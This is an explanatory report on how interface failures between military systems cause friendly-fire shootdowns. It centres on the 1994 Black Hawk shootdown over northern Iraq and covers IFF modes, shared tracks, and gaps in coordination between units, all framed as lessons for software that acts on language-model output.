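# Friendly-Fire Shootdowns Caused by Failures Between Military Systems, and Their Lessons for Language Models

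## How military forces identify aircraft, and what an interface failure is

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack by a force on its own or allied people or equipment. In several cases since 1994, much of the equipment involved had passed its own checks. US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that a US Patriot missile battery killed the two crew of a British Tornado jet in 2003, and that the jet's identification equipment had passed a ground check before the flight. The question of how working parts can combine to produce such a result now also matters outside the military, because some software acts on the output of language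 models without a person reading it first.

### From a radar echo to a decision to fire

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. A single echo gives little more than a position. When successive echoes fit the path of one moving object, software joins them into a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed, course and label.

The track is then classified and identified. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radar transmissions, and so threatens the radar itself). Identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile or unknown. A crew tracking an aircraft may have time to find out whose it is. The crew has much less time if a missile is flying at its own radar, and different orders may apply. Misclassifying a friendly aircraft as a missile can therefore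 bypass the safeguards that exist for aircraft.

Military forces identify aircraft by combining several kinds of evidence. The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described these as layers: where the object is and whether it is following agreed procedures, what the human eye can make out, what radio signals it emits, how its engine blades alter the radar echo, and whether it answers an electronic query. A person or a computer uses whatever evidence is available to classify the object as friendly, hostile, neutral or "don't know". The unit then decides whether to fire by applying its rules of engagement, the orders that govern when it may do so.

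Under the demanding rules for air combat in the 1991 Gulf War, a fighter pilot needed three things before firing: no friendly answer to the electronic question, a positive sign that the target was hostile, and agreement from a source outside the aircraft, such as an AWACS (a radar aircraft whose crew monitors and directs other aircraft). There were no friendly-fire losses in the air during the war. However, the Navy's F/A-18 lacked the equipment to satisfy the rules and could not take part in the air-to-air fighting. The Defense Science Board thought this may have prompted the later decision to spend more than $200 million on fitting 450 of the jets with question-sending units.

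Stricter rules are not always safer. The board plotted casualties as two curves. As the rules loosen, deaths from friendly fire rise and deaths from enemy fire fall, and the total is lowest somewhere in between. A friendly-fire death therefore does not by itself prove that the rules were wrong. Better identification lowers the friendly-fire curve and lets a commander fight more freely at the same risk.

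### One IFF exchange, step by step

This electronic question-and-answer system is called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The name is slightly misleading because the equipment can only identify friends.

An exchange begins when an operator or a computer picks a track and triggers the interrogator, the unit that sends the question. Its antenna transmits a short group of pulses at 1030 MHz towards the track. The form of the pulses indicates the type of question, or "mode". If the transponder, the answering unit on the aircraft, has power and the right settings, it replies at 1090 MHz. The interrogator then checks that the reply is valid and matches it to the right track, using the direction the reply came from and the time it took. A friendly symbol appears on the operator's screen only after both steps.

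What counts as a valid reply depends on the mode. Modes 1 and 2 use unencrypted codes. A Mode 1 reply is a two-digit number for the type of mission, which the crew can set in the cockpit, and a Mode 2 reply is a four-digit number for the unit or the individual aircraft. Someone has to give the receiving side the current codes. An enemy can easily copy a code, or send out its own questions and use the replies to find the aircraft. The Defense Science Board considered the second danger greater.

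Mode 4 deals with this through encryption. Both ends share a secret key that changes regularly. The question contains a coded challenge, which the transponder checks using its key. If the challenge is valid, the transponder replies after a delay that varies with the challenge, which makes the reply harder for an eavesdropper to use. Otherwise, it sends nothing. A friendly aircraft with an outdated key therefore fails to reply, just as an enemy aircraft would.

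Mode 5 is the encrypted successor. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the older equipment suffered from short range, garbled replies, fading and interference from civil air traffic control. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office in its report for fiscal year 2014, describes two additions directly relevant to fratricide. A random delay before each reply keeps the replies of aircraft flying close together from overlapping. A "lethal interrogation", a final query sent before a weapon is launched, can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby.

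A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the key to fake one. Silence is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because it has many other possible causes. The aircraft may be a civilian airliner with no military transponder, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has broken, whose crew has loaded the wrong code or key, or whose antenna is blocked by the fuselage or a hill. The interrogator may also be faulty, in which case all friendly aircraft will seem silent.

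The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends heavily on how many friendly and enemy aircraft are flying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft answer correctly and that no enemy does. If 200 friends and 1 enemy fly past a battery, then on average 4 friends and 1 enemy will be silent, so a silent aircraft is a friend four times out of five. With the same equipment but 20 friends and 20 enemies, an average of 0.4 friends and 20 enemies will be silent, so a silent aircraft is hostile about 98% of the time. Treating silence as hostile is therefore most dangerous when a force controls the air, because it has many aircraft flying and the enemy has few.

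### Sharing tracks between units

Units also learn about aircraft from each other through data links, which are radio networks, such as Link 16, that share tracks and orders automatically. Each unit transmits in time slots reserved for it. A track report carries a reference number, a position, a course and speed, and usually an identity label. To avoid duplicate reports, the unit with the best data on an object normally reports it, and the others display that report. A ship can therefore display an aircraft far beyond the range of its own radar, with an identity label that another crew chose.

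The Defense Science Board noted that military operators have traditionally resisted relying on such second-hand identification because it requires a reliable network with little delay. That was already changing by 1996, when the US Navy's cooperative engagement capability passed data precise enough for a ship to fire at a target that its own sensors could not detect.

When units share reports of the same aircraft from two sensors, the reports never match exactly. Each sensor has measurement errors, each unit's estimate of its own position and heading is inexact, and the reports may be four seconds apart, in which time a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers a kilometre. Software must therefore decide whether the two reports describe one object, a step called correlation. It compares position, height, speed, course and any IFF codes, and looks for a close enough match.

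If the software that matches reports fails to combine those of the same aircraft, that aircraft appears as two tracks. Perhaps only one carries the friendly label, so the other looks like an unknown intruder. If the software merges reports of two different aircraft, one can pick up the other's label. Requiring a closer match causes more false duplicates, and accepting a looser one causes more false mergers, so no setting eliminates both.

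### What counts as an interface failure

An interface is any point where one system or organisation passes signals, data, orders or meaning to another. Examples include the radio path between interrogator and transponder, the Link 16 message format, the printed procedure for pilots' routes home, the arrangement for getting new codes to a missile battery, and the working relationship between an army unit and an air force headquarters.

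There are good reasons for this broad definition. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) counts personnel, data and services as parts of a system, alongside hardware and software. The Defense Science Board observed that the most serious fratricide problems tend to occur "at seams and boundaries", and that cases where the shooter and victim belong to different services often need extra attention.

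An interface failure is a harmful mismatch between what one side sends, or fails to send, and what the other side takes it to mean. It can happen in three ways. In June 2013, US and allied forces ran a two-week trial of Mode 5 off the US East Coast that produced harmless examples of two of them.

- **Nothing arrives.** Some command systems in the trial held Mode 5 identifications but could not pass them directly over Link 16, because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard.
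- **Something wrong arrives.** The crew of an Aegis warship (Aegis is the US Navy's main ship-based air defence system) could not bring the system online at the start of its part in the trial, DOT&E reported, because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were incorrect. The interface here was a manual.
- **The right thing arrives and the receiver misreads it.** A screen correctly shows that no friendly reply came back, and the operator takes this to mean "enemy".

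One event can involve more than one of these failures. For example, a reply may fail to arrive, the screen may correctly show that none arrived, and the crew may then infer too much from the missing reply.

This definition is so broad that almost any accident can be made to fit it. A rough test is whether an inspector who examined each side alone, against its own specification, would have found the fault. A dead transponder would fail that inspection, so it is a component failure. But a missile crew cannot tell its silence from an enemy aircraft's, and that is an interface problem, because the interrogator and the screen are both working as designed. When a pilot ignores a clear order that he has received and understood, the failure is neither kind, and calling it an interface failure would hide what happened.

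### Why separate checks miss these failures

Assurance is the testing, analysis and approval that justify trusting a system in a stated use. Under separate assurance, each system is assessed alone, against its own specification and usually under its own programme office, so the combination may never be assessed. The number of combinations grows quickly as systems are added. Ten types of equipment that can all exchange signals form 45 pairs, as well as larger groups.

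Mode 5 illustrates how building to a shared standard can help a great deal without being sufficient. The US services developed their sets separately but to common national and NATO standards. In its report for fiscal year 2006, DOT&E warned of a significant risk that equipment from so many programmes and vendors might not work together and might fail to prevent fratricide. The 2013 trial, in which aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties, partly eased the concern. Many fighters, helicopters and ground radars exchanged interrogations and replies successfully. Patriot and Aegis, which both fire missiles at aircraft, showed deficiencies during interrogation and needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation, and DOT&E required further joint tests of both.

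Joint trials are expensive and cover only the situations that someone thought to fly. Interface hazard analysis complements them with a systematic search, on paper, for ways in which exchanges between systems could cause harm. MIL-STD-882E divides this work among several tasks, none of which has that name. Task 204 covers hazards within a single subsystem. Task 205 covers hazards in the integrated system, including the interfaces between subsystems and with people. Under Task 208, the analyst considers what would happen if each function or interface were lost, degraded, faulty, late or out of sequence. Task 209 applies to a "system-of-systems", a set of interdependent systems that together provide some capability. The analyst must look for hazards that would not exist without the combination and trace each one to particular interfaces, data and responsible parties.

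For an IFF reply, the analyst asks roughly what the missile crew and its software will do if the reply never comes, comes after the decision to fire, or is attached to the neighbouring track. If a track with no reply remains a candidate for attack, the analyst has found a hazard, even though the transponder and the interrogator both meet their specifications. Misreadings are harder to catch with this method. Task 208's list of faults covers signals that are missing, wrong or late, but the analyst will find a correct signal that people misunderstand only by also asking what the person receiving it will believe. The standard allows this question because it treats the human as an element that receives inputs and produces outputs.

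The Department of Defense issued this edition in May 2012 and amended it in September 2023. Most of the changes listed in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) concern harm to civilians, and none alters the analysis tasks. By 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, according to DeLuca, and was considering a successor, 882F. The edition was still in use on 1 May 2026, when a Department of the Air Force safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), cited it.

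The numbered tasks are optional, which makes the standard less useful for preventing failures between systems. A contractor has to perform them only if the contract names them. Without them, the standard still requires a search for hazards that covers interfaces, including human ones, but not the separate system-of-systems analysis in Task 209. When a missile battery, an aircraft and a headquarters network come from different programmes, even a thorough contractor on each one may not be required to examine all three together.

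## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: what happened and why identification failed

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991, when the United States and 12 other countries sent aid and troops to northern Iraq after a Kurdish revolt there. Coalition fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, and US Army helicopters carried people and supplies inside it. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two of those helicopters, both Black Hawks, killing everyone aboard. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, count 15 Americans among the 26 dead. The others were British, French and Turkish officers and Kurds.

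The helicopters had the wrong IFF code set, and the usual short explanation is that this kept the fighters' electronic query from getting a friendly reply. It is much less certain that the wrong code made any difference.

### From take-off to the missiles

Published times for the shootdown differ by an hour, probably because Turkish clocks were three hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) that month and Iraqi clocks were four hours ahead. The Virginian-Pilot (1994), a newspaper, reported that the F-15s entered northern Iraq at 11:20 local time. *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on system safety by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, gives the time as 10:20. All times below are in UTC and follow the official investigation board's timeline, which Leveson reproduces.

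The two Black Hawks took off from Diyarbakir, in south-eastern Turkey, at 05:22. They called the AWACS, which was over Turkey, as they entered the zone at 06:21. Three minutes later they landed at Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq where the Army had its forward headquarters. The Army commander there was handing over to a successor and wanted to introduce him to Kurdish leaders farther south. At 06:54 the helicopters left for Irbil, a town deep in the zone, and reported this to the AWACS. As usual, they flew low along the valleys to hide from Iraqi air defences. At 07:11 they entered the mountains and faded from the AWACS's screens.

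The F-15s had left Incirlik air base in Turkey at 06:35. Their job was to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft before other coalition aircraft entered, and the day's flight schedule gave them no reason to think anyone had gone in ahead of them. A captain led the pair. His wingman, the pilot of the second aircraft, was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron on the ground but took the captain's orders in the air.

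The table lists the F-15s' actions in the last ten minutes alongside the helicopters' IFF replies that reached the AWACS, which had its own interrogator.

| Time (UTC) | The F-15s | Helicopter IFF replies reaching the AWACS |
|---|---|---|
| 07:20 | Both aircraft enter the zone. | None |
| 07:22 | The lead pilot reports a radar contact 40 nautical miles (74 km) away. A controller on the AWACS answers "clean there": he has nothing at that spot. | None |
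| 07:23 | The F-15s close on the contact. | Intermittent |
| 07:25 | The lead pilot reports the contact again, now about 20 nautical miles away. The answer is "hits there". | Increasingly frequent |
| 07:26 | The F-15s continue to close. | Continuous |
| 07:28 | The lead pilot sees a helicopter 5 nautical miles away. Both pilots fly past for a look. | Too close to the F-15s' own returns for the crew to tell apart |
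| 07:29 | The lead pilot tells the wingman to arm his missiles and reports "engaged" to the AWACS. | As above |
| 07:30 | Each pilot fires one missile, and both hit. | |

"Hits there" meant only that the controller now had a radar return as well. He would have said "paint there" for a friendly aircraft. Nobody on the AWACS mentioned the Black Hawks, although the crew knew they had flown into the zone. According to The Virginian-Pilot, the crew first learned that something might be wrong when they received a request to locate the helicopters, about 45 minutes after the launch.

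### Two codes, and a choice of modes

Operation Provide Comfort used different Mode 1 codes inside and outside the no-fly zone. That day the code was 42 outside and 52 inside. The F-15 pilots changed from 42 to 52 at their last checkpoint before the zone, but the Black Hawk pilots stayed on 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely flew inside the zone on the outside code, and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

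A ground check of a Black Hawk's transponder would not have revealed the problem, because 42 was a valid code and the transponder could send it correctly. The mismatch arose only at the interface between the two aircraft, when a fighter checked for code 52 and the helicopter was set to 42. Whether the mismatch did any harm is disputed.

The helicopters' Mode 2 codes were correct. They matched the codes in the Air Tasking Order, the daily list of flights. This should have counted for more than the Mode 1 error, because the Airspace Control Order, the standing rulebook for all crews in the operation, named Modes 2 and 4 as the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft in the zone. That is GAO's account, and its investigators reviewed the order. (*Engineering a Safer World* gives Modes 1 and 4, which looks like a slip.)

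In his briefing before the flight, however, the lead pilot said that the pair would use Modes 1 and 4. He may have left out Mode 2 for convenience, because a single Mode 1 code covered every coalition aircraft in the zone, while Mode 2 has 4,096 possible codes and a pilot has to know which one belongs to which aircraft. Of the two unencrypted modes, the fighters therefore planned to use only Mode 1, which the helicopters had set to the wrong code.

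### Did the wrong code cause the silence?

By the lead pilot's later account, he first queried the contact in Mode 1 and got no reply. He then queried it in Mode 4 for four or five seconds. A friendly symbol appeared for about a second, then vanished for the rest of the query. After his second call to the AWACS, he tried both modes again without success. The wingman tried Mode 4 once and also got no reply. With his missiles armed, the lead pilot made a last Mode 1 check, saw no reply, and fired.

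Much of this account comes from memory. The lead pilot forgot to switch on his cockpit video recorder, and both pilots gave their accounts knowing they might be charged with negligent homicide.

In May 1994, Major General James Andrus, the president of the investigation board, gave the opinion that the F-15s received no Mode 1 reply because the helicopters had the outside code set. An Air Force task force later reviewed the lead pilot's testimony and reached a different conclusion, and GAO agreed with the task force.

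The argument depends on how the pilot had set his interrogator. When set to check for code 52, it does not show a reply of 42 as friendly, but another setting displays any Mode 1 or 2 reply, whatever the code. The board's report described three of the lead pilot's attempts, and he testified that he used the second setting on one of them. The task force found that he had also described a fourth attempt on that setting, which was missing from the board's report. He made it when he was closer to the helicopters, while the AWACS was receiving Mode 1 and 2 replies from them more and more often. A reply of 42 should have appeared on his display on both attempts, but he reported none.

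So if the testimony is right, something other than the code blocked or hid the replies on those two attempts, and it would probably have blocked or hidden a reply of 52 too. This is the main reason to doubt that setting the correct code would have saved the helicopters. The correct code might still have helped on an attempt where the interrogator was checking only for 52.

The correction's weak point is that it depends on the settings a pilot described nine days after the shootdown. If he misremembered, and his interrogator was set to 52 every time, the wrong code would explain the missing Mode 1 replies. But Andrus relied on the same testimony, and it contradicts his explanation. When GAO questioned him, Andrus said that the pilot's statement on the day of the shootdown differed from his later testimony, which made it hard to establish how many times the pilot had queried the helicopters.

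The Department of Defense did not defend the code explanation when it commented on a draft of the review. It agreed that the differences between the two reports would not have changed Andrus's wider conclusion that a chain of errors ended in a mistaken visual identification. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June 1998, GAO repeated that Andrus had "erroneously concluded" that the code caused the missing response.

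The Mode 1 code cannot explain the missing Mode 4 replies, because Mode 4 uses a separate encryption key. Later accounts have sometimes confused the two modes. Leveson and colleagues wrote that the board had attributed the missing Mode 4 reply to the helicopters' wrong code, and that GAO had found that a Mode 4 reply should have appeared regardless. *Engineering a Safer World* correctly reports that the board's explanation concerned Mode 1 and that the finding that corrected it concerned Modes 1 and 2.

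### The missing Mode 4 reply

A valid Mode 4 reply should have identified the helicopters as friendly, but the lead pilot's account changed. In his statement on the day of the shootdown, he reported a negative Mode 1 and a positive Mode 4. Testifying to the board on 23 April, he said the positive Mode 4 indication had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system.

The pilot's decision to disregard the one-second friendly symbol makes sense only if F-15 interrogators often displayed false Mode 4 replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot starts out 95% sure that the contact is not a friend, because the schedule shows nobody there. Suppose also that a friendly helicopter in the mountains produces a second of valid reply and then silence on 1 query in 5, and that a glitch produces the same pattern for a hostile helicopter on 1 query in 200. The symbol then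 moves the odds from 19 to 1 against a friend to about 2 to 1 in favour. But if glitches produce the pattern on 1 query in 10, the odds are still more than 9 to 1 against.

A few days after the shootdown, the board had technicians test the interrogators in both F-15s. The lead aircraft's set had no fault that would have stopped it from querying and displaying Modes 1, 2 and 4. The wingman's set could query in all three modes and display replies in Modes 1 and 2, but it could not display the Mode 4 signals that the test equipment generated. Two Air Force laboratories then took the components apart, without recalibrating them, and reported no problem that would have affected their performance.

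The pilots who had flown the same two F-15s immediately before and after the shootdown testified that they had successfully queried other aircraft in Modes 1 and 4, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Perhaps the wingman's set had an intermittent fault, or perhaps the trouble lay between the set and the test equipment. A fault in the wingman's set would not explain why the lead pilot got no steady reply. But it would mean that the wingman's failed query could not confirm the lead pilot's result, because the wingman would have seen no reply even from a helicopter that was answering correctly.

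Less evidence survived from the helicopters. The missile, the crash and the fire destroyed one transponder. A Defense Department laboratory examined what was left of the other and concluded that it had been switched on, but could not tell whether it had been fully working. The replies that reached the AWACS show that at least one transponder was answering in Modes 1 and 2 during the F-15s' approach, but they do not show that Mode 4 was working.

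Andrus listed five possible causes in his opinion, which GAO reprinted, and did not choose between them:

- Both F-15 pilots selected the wrong interrogation mode.
- Both interrogators processed the replies incorrectly.
- Both helicopters had the wrong transponder codes loaded.
- The two helicopters, answering close together with the same code, garbled each other's replies.
- The mountains and the helicopters' low altitude kept interrupting the line of sight.

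The commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the suggestion that his crews had loaded the codes wrongly, because nothing in the board's report supported it. The head of US European Command agreed. Andrus's wording did not change, but the objection was attached to the file.

The one-second reply, if genuine, also counts against wrongly loaded codes, because at least one Black Hawk must have had the right key to send it. Selecting the wrong mode would tend to produce no reply at all. Garbling and an interrupted line of sight fit an intermittent reply much better. But an interrupted line of sight is hard to reconcile with the lead pilot's radar, which picked up the helicopters well enough for him to lock on and report their position twice. The investigators also tried re-enactments with the same F-15s and different Black Hawks, but these did not explain the failure, and nobody has established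 its cause.

The electronic part of the case can therefore be only partly categorized. It would be an interface failure if the replies were garbled, and a component failure if a transponder or interrogator was faulty.

The missing replies were poor evidence that the helicopters were Iraqi. An officer who ran the squadrons' weekly meetings testified that he had told crews every week that any helicopter they picked up on radar over the zone was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations. He also warned them that mountains or an equipment fault could easily prevent an electronic identification. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, he advised them that it is "better to miss a shot than be wrong". The rules of engagement required the F-15 pilots to identify the helicopters by eye, so the missing replies alone did not give them permission to fire.

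### The visual check

The lead pilot stayed high for as long as he could because, he told GAO, he was worried about ground fire, flying into the ground and hostile aircraft. He then dropped down for a look that he said lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". He passed the helicopters at more than 500 miles per hour (800 km/h), about 1,000 feet to one side and a few hundred feet above. He was also trying to keep his wing tips clear of the mountains, making a radio call and pulling out a booklet of helicopter silhouettes. By his own account, he managed three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each.

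He decided they were Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks looked more like Hinds than usual that day because they carried large external fuel tanks for the long trip, one on each side. A Hind has short wings that carry weapons, and a pilot passing quickly could mistake the tanks for those weapons.

None of the pictures of Black Hawks in the F-15 pilots' training showed the external tanks. The Army had supplied the helicopter photographs and had taken them from the ground, where soldiers usually see helicopters. Fighter pilots normally see them from above and behind, so the photographs were accurate but little use to them. In the pilots' last recognition training before the shootdown, only 5% of the slides showed helicopters. Their briefings had also never mentioned that Iraqi Hinds were light brown and tan. The Black Hawks' dark green would have been a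 useful clue to a pilot who knew this, although it also made them blend into the valley.

Each Black Hawk carried six American flags, each two feet by three. To find out whether the pilots should have seen them, the board had other pilots re-create the encounter with F-15s and Black Hawks. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the test pilots could not identify the helicopters or make out any of the flags. Passes like the ones the lead pilot described therefore could not have produced a reliable identification, which helps explain his mistake but makes his certainty harder to justify. He told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag. He had assumed that the helicopters, which he took for Hinds, were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he accepted that they could have been Syrian or Iranian.

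The wingman should have provided an independent check. The lead pilot reported two Hinds by radio and asked him to confirm. The wingman, who flew past at a greater distance and looked for two to three seconds, answered "Tally two". The lead pilot took this to mean that the wingman had also identified two Hinds. The wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

The wingman told investigators that he had not identified the helicopters as either friendly or hostile. He had expected to see Hinds because the lead pilot had called them out, and he saw nothing that contradicted this. On that account, his "confirmation" largely repeated the lead pilot's judgement. But the wingman's story also changed. About six months later, at the hearing on whether he should face a court-martial, he said he had been able to identify the helicopters as Hinds.

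The order of the radio calls became the central legal question. The lead pilot testified that he had received the wingman's answer, "Tally two," before he told the AWACS he was engaging. The wingman testified that the "engaged" call had come first, so he believed the identification was already settled and meant "Tally two" only as a report that he had the targets in sight. The investigation board, and an officer who conducted a preliminary inquiry, concluded that the lead pilot had reasonably taken "Tally two" as confirmation. The military judge who heard the evidence against the wingman thought the wingman's sequence more likely and recommended dismissing the charges, and the Air Force dropped them.

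In either version, the words arrived intact but the two men gave them different meanings, which a short question would have resolved. This is a much clearer interface failure than the problem with the Mode 1 code. *Engineering a Safer World* links it to fighter pilots' custom of saying as little as possible on the radio, which made them reluctant to check what a vague answer meant.

The F-15 pilots had time to ask a question before they fired. The helicopters were slow, posed no threat to the fighters and were flying away from the area the coalition was protecting on the ground. The operation's mission director told GAO that the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone to the south. The wingman said that in hindsight they should have made another pass.

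The operation's commander thought the F-15 pilots had hurried partly because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. F-16 pilots had the operation's only fighter shootdown until then, and he described a rivalry between the two groups. This is one officer's opinion about other people's motives, and nobody can check it. But the pilots had time to spare when they chose to fire after a single brief pass, and a mismatch between systems does not explain that human judgement.

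Commanders began making changes the next day. They tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters and had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades, where a pilot above could see them. Helicopter crews were told to use the inside code in the zone. By January 1996, fighter units had a new training program that showed aircraft from many angles and in different paint schemes.

A new rule also required every aircraft in the operation to pass a Mode 4 check, with the result confirmed aloud, before it entered the zone. The board's timeline shows a controller on the AWACS checking the F-15s' Mode 4 shortly after they took off, but no such check of the Black Hawks. The required check tested an interrogator and a transponder together, with that day's keys loaded, so it would catch a dead transponder or a wrong key. It could not rule out that, half an hour later, replies would be garbled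 or a mountain would block the signal.

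## The 1994 shootdown: why information held by one unit did not reach another

The AWACS crew had heard from the Black Hawks by radio less than half an hour before the F-15 pilots first reported an unknown contact. By the second report, the AWACS was also receiving the helicopters' IFF replies, but nobody on board told the pilots about the helicopters.

Fighter pilots had hardly any way to learn where the helicopters were except through the AWACS. In the opinion that GAO reprinted, Andrus wrote that other crews normally learned the helicopters' routes and times only if the helicopter crews radioed them to the AWACS and its crew passed them on.

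### What the AWACS crew knew

About 19 people worked in the back of the AWACS, a converted Boeing 707, under a mission crew commander. An officer known as the "Duke" flew with them, representing the air headquarters at Incirlik and reporting to a mission director on the ground. The table shows what the main people involved believed in the last minutes before the shootdown. It is based on GAO's review and the work of Leveson and colleagues.

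| Person | Job | What he knew or believed |
|---|---|---|
| En route controller | Handling aircraft on their way to and from the no-fly zone | He had taken the helicopters' radio calls and thought they were near the border. |
| Zone controller | Handling aircraft inside the zone | Nobody had handed the helicopters over to him. |
| Senior director | Supervising the controllers | He assumed that the helicopters had landed. |
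| Air surveillance officer | Supervising the identification of unknown aircraft | He had noticed that the helicopters' symbol no longer matched any radar return. |
| Duke | Representing the air headquarters | He was following the intercept and thought it might be an Iraqi trap. |
| F-15 pilots | Searching the zone for Iraqi aircraft | They thought that no friendly aircraft had entered before them. |
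| Black Hawk pilots | Carrying passengers to Irbil | They thought that the AWACS was tracking them. |

The AWACS crew could recognise the helicopters partly because the Black Hawks had the wrong Mode 1 code set. According to the board's timeline in *Engineering a Safer World*, at 06:16 UTC the crew had the senior director's screen set to display an H whenever the AWACS received code 42 from the helicopters. Stars and Stripes (1994), the US military newspaper, reported that the AWACS could track them despite the wrong code. If the helicopters had changed to code 52, as the rules required, the H would presumably have disappeared unless somebody reset the display.

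The en route controller labelled the helicopters' track when they called at the edge of the zone, and again when they left Zakhu. In the second call the pilots said they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima". The controller heard this but did not know that Lima was the code name for Irbil, deep inside the zone, and he did not look it up. He assumed the helicopters would stay near the border as they usually did. The Black Hawk pilots had believed that AWACS crews used these code names. After the shootdown the controller searched for the list of names and found it in the surveillance section of the AWACS aircraft.

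When the helicopters faded from the screens at 07:11, the H disappeared, but the computer kept moving their labelled track at its last known speed and direction. Two minutes later, the surveillance officer put a large arrow and a blinking light on the senior director's console to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, and the system removed both after 60 seconds. At 07:21, a minute after the F-15s entered the zone, the en route controller deleted the track label.

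At his court-martial, the senior director gave two reasons for deleting the helicopters' symbol. The crew assumed the helicopters had landed, and because the AWACS was sending its picture to commanders on the ground by data link, the crew did not want to transmit a position they could not vouch for. He argued that suspending the symbol would not have helped because they did not know where the helicopters had landed. The concern about the position was reasonable, but deleting the symbol also removed what the crew did know, that two friendly helicopters had entered the zone and had not reported leaving it.

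The H reappeared at 07:24, before the F-15s made their second report. The en route controller then marked the returns as "unknown, pending, unevaluated" and tried to interrogate them. Andrus concluded that the mission crew commander, the senior director and both controllers had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the F-15s' contact, but he found no evidence that any of them had recognised it or acted on it. The crew knew that the helicopters had set out, but the evidence does not establish that they knew the F-15s were chasing those helicopters.

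The AWACS crew was poorly prepared to combine this information. According to Leveson and colleagues, it was their first day working together. They had done only one of the two required simulator sessions, with some members missing, out-of-date maps and no Black Hawks on the list of friendly aircraft. The mission crew commander had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Experienced staff flew with each new crew on its first mission to explain local practice, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area, where he read a book and napped. An inspection of the AWACS alone would have found most of these faults, so the crew's silence was partly a component failure, although it caused an interface to fail.

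### A flight schedule without times

The daily Air Tasking Order listed flying times for other aircraft but only "as required" for the Black Hawks. GAO attributed this to the Black Hawks' uncertain schedules. Army crews adapted their flights to each day's needs, but the air planners published each order at about 11:30 the morning before.

The Army headquarters sent the air planners a weekly helicopter schedule, but it was too incomplete to plan with. Its daily update reports also lacked full flight details and came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for sending them to the air headquarters. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. An officer had once linked the two headquarters, but his position disappeared in a reorganisation that began in September 1991, and nobody took over his duties.

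The F-15 pilots read the blank entry together with the Airspace Control Order, which barred every aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots. "As required" accurately described the helicopters' plans, and the rule was real, but together they led the pilots to believe that the zone was empty. At 07:15, when the helicopters had been inside the zone for almost an hour, the lead pilot checked in with the Duke, who answered "negative words", meaning that nothing relevant had changed since the briefing.

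Pilots in an F-16 squadron did have the helicopters' times. Leveson and colleagues explain that their squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s never flew such low-level missions, and the leader of their squadron had not made that effort.

The F-16 squadron's initiative also kept the task force commander, Brigadier General Pilkington, from noticing the problem. He flew F-16s and attended the F-16 briefings, where he saw the helicopter times and assumed that every squadron received them. He had personally checked the safety procedures the day before the shootdown and apparently found them in order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*.

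### Two radio frequencies

The helicopters stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft travelling to and from the zone, while the F-15s switched to the one used inside it. The Black Hawk crews therefore could not hear the fighters report a contact at the helicopters' position, or the lead pilot announce that he was engaging.

Even on a common frequency, the F-15s and Black Hawks probably could not have talked to each other. *Engineering a Safer World* also describes a problem with their radios. The F-15s had HAVE QUICK II, which resists jamming by changing frequency many times a second. One Black Hawk had an older, incompatible version. The other had the right version, but the air headquarters had refused to supply the codes needed to synchronise it because not all of the Army's helicopters had the equipment.

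The F-15s' radios could also work in an ordinary mode. The Airspace Control Order required pilots to use that mode when certain aircraft without HAVE QUICK II were in the zone, but its list of those aircraft did not include the Black Hawks. GAO's account confirms the separate frequencies and the later installation of new radios, but the equipment details come from Leveson's book.

Pilkington testified that people had described the helicopters' use of the en route frequency to him as a safety measure, since the helicopters lacked the newer radios. That would have made sense if someone had also arranged for the fighters to talk to them. Helicopter pilots had asked for such a link in October 1993, after fighters had locked their radars onto them an unacceptable number of times, but nothing changed until after the shootdown. That testimony appears in a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died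 in one of the helicopters, and Leveson and colleagues repeat it.

Either the different frequencies or the incompatible radios would have been enough to keep the pilots from talking. Changing frequency alone would therefore probably not have saved the helicopters, and anyone trying to prevent another shootdown has to fix both problems.

### Controllers divided by zone

Controllers normally transferred responsibility for an aircraft when it entered the no-fly zone. But helicopters usually stayed just inside the border for a short time, and handing them over and back probably seemed a waste of effort, so the en route controller kept them. As a result, on 14 April nobody had told the controller responsible for warning aircraft inside the zone about two helicopters there.

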